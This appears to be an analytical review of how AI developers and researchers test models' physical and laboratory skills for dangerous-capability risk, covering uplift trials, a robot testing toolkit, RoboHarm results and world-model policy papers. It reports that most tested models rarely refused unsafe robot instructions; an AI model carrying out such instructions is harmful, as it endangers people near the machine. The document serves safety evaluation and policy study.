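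This is closer to laboratory work than a written exam is, because the model has to carry a task through several stages. But a simulation includes only the physical problems its designers built in, so success there is weak evidence that a model could handle real equipment. Turner also cites Bio-Probe, a test based on 21 unpublished results from real experiments. The model predicts which hypotheses each experiment supported, but doesn't carry out the experiments.

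OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, lists further tests on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and predicting how proteins behave. These tests cover some of the reasoning behind practical work, but a person may still be unable to fix a problem that the model has diagnosed correctly.

Less is public about human uplift trials at Google DeepMind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counted the reports on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the most detailed of spring 2025. But in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or four other developers. That list is more than a year old and covers only what companies had disclosed.

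Time is one obstacle to testing people in a laboratory. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that its testers got access on October 26, delivered first findings four days later and finished on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The 2025 trial of beginners in a laboratory took eight weeks, so a similar trial could not have fitted into the three weeks between access and release. Developers could run one on an earlier version, though the results would describe a different model, or run it after release, though the results would arrive late.

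Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model reaches CB-1. It deals with part of this uncertainty by treating Mythos 5.1 as though it does and applying the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the same approach. A missing bench test therefore matters less for these models than it seems to, because a worrying result would mostly confirm what Anthropic already assumes.

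That precaution doesn't cover a robot controller built by someone else. It could also miss a model whose physical skill improves faster than its knowledge. Anthropic's policy allows the company to skip expensive work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not push the frontier. If "frontier" means performance on biology questions, a model with ordinary scores but much better control of a robot might not receive closer testing.

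Developers do measure physical skill outside dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" among the new models' achievements.

### A common testing kit for robots

Physical tests are slow partly because each laboratory builds its own. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) introduces open-source software that lets researchers reuse parts of a test. The software has separate parts for the task, the robot and the controller, so a researcher can replace the controller without changing the rest.

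A language model needs an adapter, which supplies camera images, instructions for the robot and a set of commands. Two commands end a trial. The model uses one to report that the task is done and the other to give up and state a reason, which is how it can refuse. A vision-language-action model (VLA) connects directly and has no command for refusing.

Programs called guards can change or block each movement before it happens, for instance by limiting how far a robot arm moves at once. They let researchers study unsafe behaviour while preventing the kinds that would endanger people or equipment.

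Leet and colleagues demonstrated the software with two small benchmarks on a two-armed robot. In the first, five language models each made 20 attempts at each of four tasks: stacking bowls, putting something in a safe, sorting objects and capping a pen. GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Claude Opus 5. With 80 trials per model, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 15 points, so the newer models were better at these tasks, though four tasks are too few to represent manual skill in general.

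The second benchmark gave six models four unsafe instructions from RoboHarm. Four models refused to harm a baby doll in most trials, but no model refused any of the other three tasks more than 5% of the time, which is once in 20 trials. Even a model that never refused a task in 20 trials might sometimes do so. The highest refusal rate $r$ that would still produce no refusals at least 5% of the time satisfies

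$$(1-r)^{20} = 0.05$$

which gives a rate of about 14%.

In RoboHarm's first published results, GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100 trials across all five tasks, but in the later demonstration it refused the doll task more than half the time. The set-up, the model version or the way people counted refusals must have made a large difference, so a refusal rate from one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

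The demonstrations show that physical testing can be quick. The first model took less than two days to set up and run on each benchmark, and each further model took three to eight hours. The demonstrations don't measure what video training contributes, because every controller was a general language model. The same software accepts controllers with and without video training, so it could compare two that differ only in that training.

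### Counting the body as well as the model

Testing a model by itself may miss abilities that appear once someone connects it to a machine. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use "embodiment gain" to mean the improvement in what a model can do when it has sensors and moving parts. They group it with other gains that need no new model, such as those from longer reasoning or better software tools. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, but the paper is a policy argument and doesn't describe how the company tests its models.

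They start from the fact that most safety rules apply to a model before release. Those rules work if the developer can find out what the model will be able to do. But after release, other people can connect the model to equipment the developer never tested, and its abilities and risks may then change from informational to physical.

Goemans and colleagues present embodiment gain as a future concern and don't measure it. The touch-sensor test by Zhou and colleagues provides a measurement, since the same GPT-6 Astra model did much better at tasks that depend on contact once it received force readings. A test with cameras alone would have badly understated what the model could do with better equipment.

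Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still sets the limit. The Inspect Robots results support it, because replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on the same arms raised the score by 33 points. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that evaluators should vary both the model and the body. Goemans and colleagues likewise want to add to model-level rules rather than replace them.

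Testing the whole system is difficult because no single company controls it, and neither the model's developer nor the robot's maker can foresee every combination of model and robot. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with hardware manufacturers and keep reassessing models after release. They also want developers to ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. For physical work, those resources would have to include the robot, its sensors and any recordings available for training.

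### Evidence and forecast in two policy papers

Two policy papers from July 2026 deal specifically with world models and security. Tran (2026) wrote *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) wrote *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

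Most of Tran's evidence concerns unreliability. One study she cites examined world models for driving and robotics and found errors such as objects passing through barriers. No model averaged above 3 out of 4 on the study's safety criteria. In another study, researchers altered the inputs to a driving model and produced the distortion they wanted in up to 55% of attempts. A driving system trained on the altered videos planned about 20% worse. Tran also relies on Physics-IQ's small comparison of realism and physical accuracy.

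Her main warnings are forecasts. She expects that a robust world model could reduce the need for physical tests and specialist software in weapons programmes, which could help less capable states catch up. She also expects drones to navigate better without GPS, and attacks on industrial equipment to require less knowledge of that equipment. She gives no measurement of the gain in any of these cases.

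For now, Tran's evidence weakens the first forecast. A model whose physics errors are easy to miss is dangerous to rely on, so it is also a poor substitute for weapons tests. Tran acknowledges that real-world validation would still be necessary. Better models could change this, and the warning is reasonable as a guide to what to watch for.

Tran argues that developers built model cards and red teaming mainly for systems whose output people can read. A latent prediction model such as V-JEPA 2 produces numbers, so a fault may appear only when another system acts on them. She also notes that a US Defense Department manual requires tests of AI systems under hostile conditions but doesn't require anyone to check the simulated world in which a system was trained.

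Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. In their example, a car trains in a simulation that understates the risk of skidding. If its developers test the car in the same simulation, it can drive too fast and still score well. An evaluation of hazardous skill run only inside a learned simulation would have the same weakness, and could overstate or understate the skill.

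Their forecasts about security resemble Tran's. They expect world models to make capable drones and robots cheaper, which could give groups with fewer resources an advantage. They also expect knowledge of manual work, such as how a crane operator makes a lift, to pass from workers to the companies that build the models. This would capture tacit knowledge, but the brief offers no trial showing that it has happened. The brief discloses that Fei-Fei Li, one of its authors, runs World Labs, a company that develops world models.

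Zhang and colleagues want safeguards to depend on where and how people use a system rather than on its type, because one network can now generate video, simulate a scene and control a robot. This makes sense for preventing accidents in hospitals or on roads, where a regulator can inspect the product. It is less useful against deliberate misuse, because someone who downloads a model to cause harm won't seek certification.

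Neither paper measures whether a video model helps a person or robot do hazardous manual work. Their main security examples involve states, armed forces and infrastructure, so they provide little evidence on this narrower question.

### Access, materials and existing tools

A sceptic could agree that these tests are missing and still think the gap matters little, because manual skill doesn't supply materials, equipment or a workspace. If most attempts fail for lack of these, better skill will rarely change the outcome.

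A simple model makes the argument clearer. Let $a$ be the chance that someone gets the necessary access and $s$ the chance that they then do the work successfully:

$$P(\text{success}) = a \times s$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 2% and $s$ is 10%, so that 0.2% of attempts succeed. An AI system that raises $s$ to 15% raises overall success to 0.3%. If better controls on materials then halve $a$, success falls to 0.15%, below the original 0.2%. Governments can pursue such controls without knowing what any model can do. For example, Goemans and colleagues mention a US plan that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders.

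In this model, restricted access keeps the absolute increase small, but the AI system still makes success one and a half times as likely. The value of $a$ also varies from person to person. It may be close to 100% for someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory, and success then depends on skill. No public study measures how large the barriers of access and skill are for the people who cause most concern.

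Existing tools are another reason for doubt. Tran points out that state weapons programmes already have specialised simulation software, validated against decades of test data. To add to the danger, a general world model would have to improve on that software or serve people who have nothing comparable. Individuals can already use instructional videos and general AI models. Since Anthropic assumes that its models give significant help with known weapons, a video model would add to the danger only by providing something those models don't.

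### What each kind of study can establish

Researchers have three harmless ways to gather evidence on these questions, each with published examples.

| Design | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in task | The laboratory robot BioProVLA-Agent closing lids and placing tubes | How reliably a system does that physical task | Whether the skill carries over to hazardous work |
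| Comparison with existing resources | The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 beginners | What AI adds to the internet and instructional video | Which part of the AI's training produced any benefit |
| Comparison with and without video pretraining | The ZimaBlue robot's household tasks | What the added video contributes to a controller | Whether the controller beats tools people already have |

The last comparison does not measure risk. Suppose a controller succeeds 40% of the time without video pretraining and 60% with it, while a general model that anyone can use succeeds 55% of the time on the same robot. Video pretraining raises the controller's success rate by 20 percentage points, but the controller gives a user only 5 points more than the general model already does.

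A single study could combine all three designs by giving the same ordinary task to a general model, a controller with video pretraining and an otherwise identical controller without it. No published study appears to have done this. Such a study would need many trials because the important differences may be only a few percentage points.

Even then, the answer would depend on the stand-in task. Researchers can check part of this problem safely by testing whether success on one set of ordinary tasks predicts success on another. So far it seems to predict poorly, since GPT-6 Astra did far better in RoboHarm than at ordinary desk work. If one benchmark predicts another so badly, researchers can't infer much from either about a hazardous task that nobody has tested.
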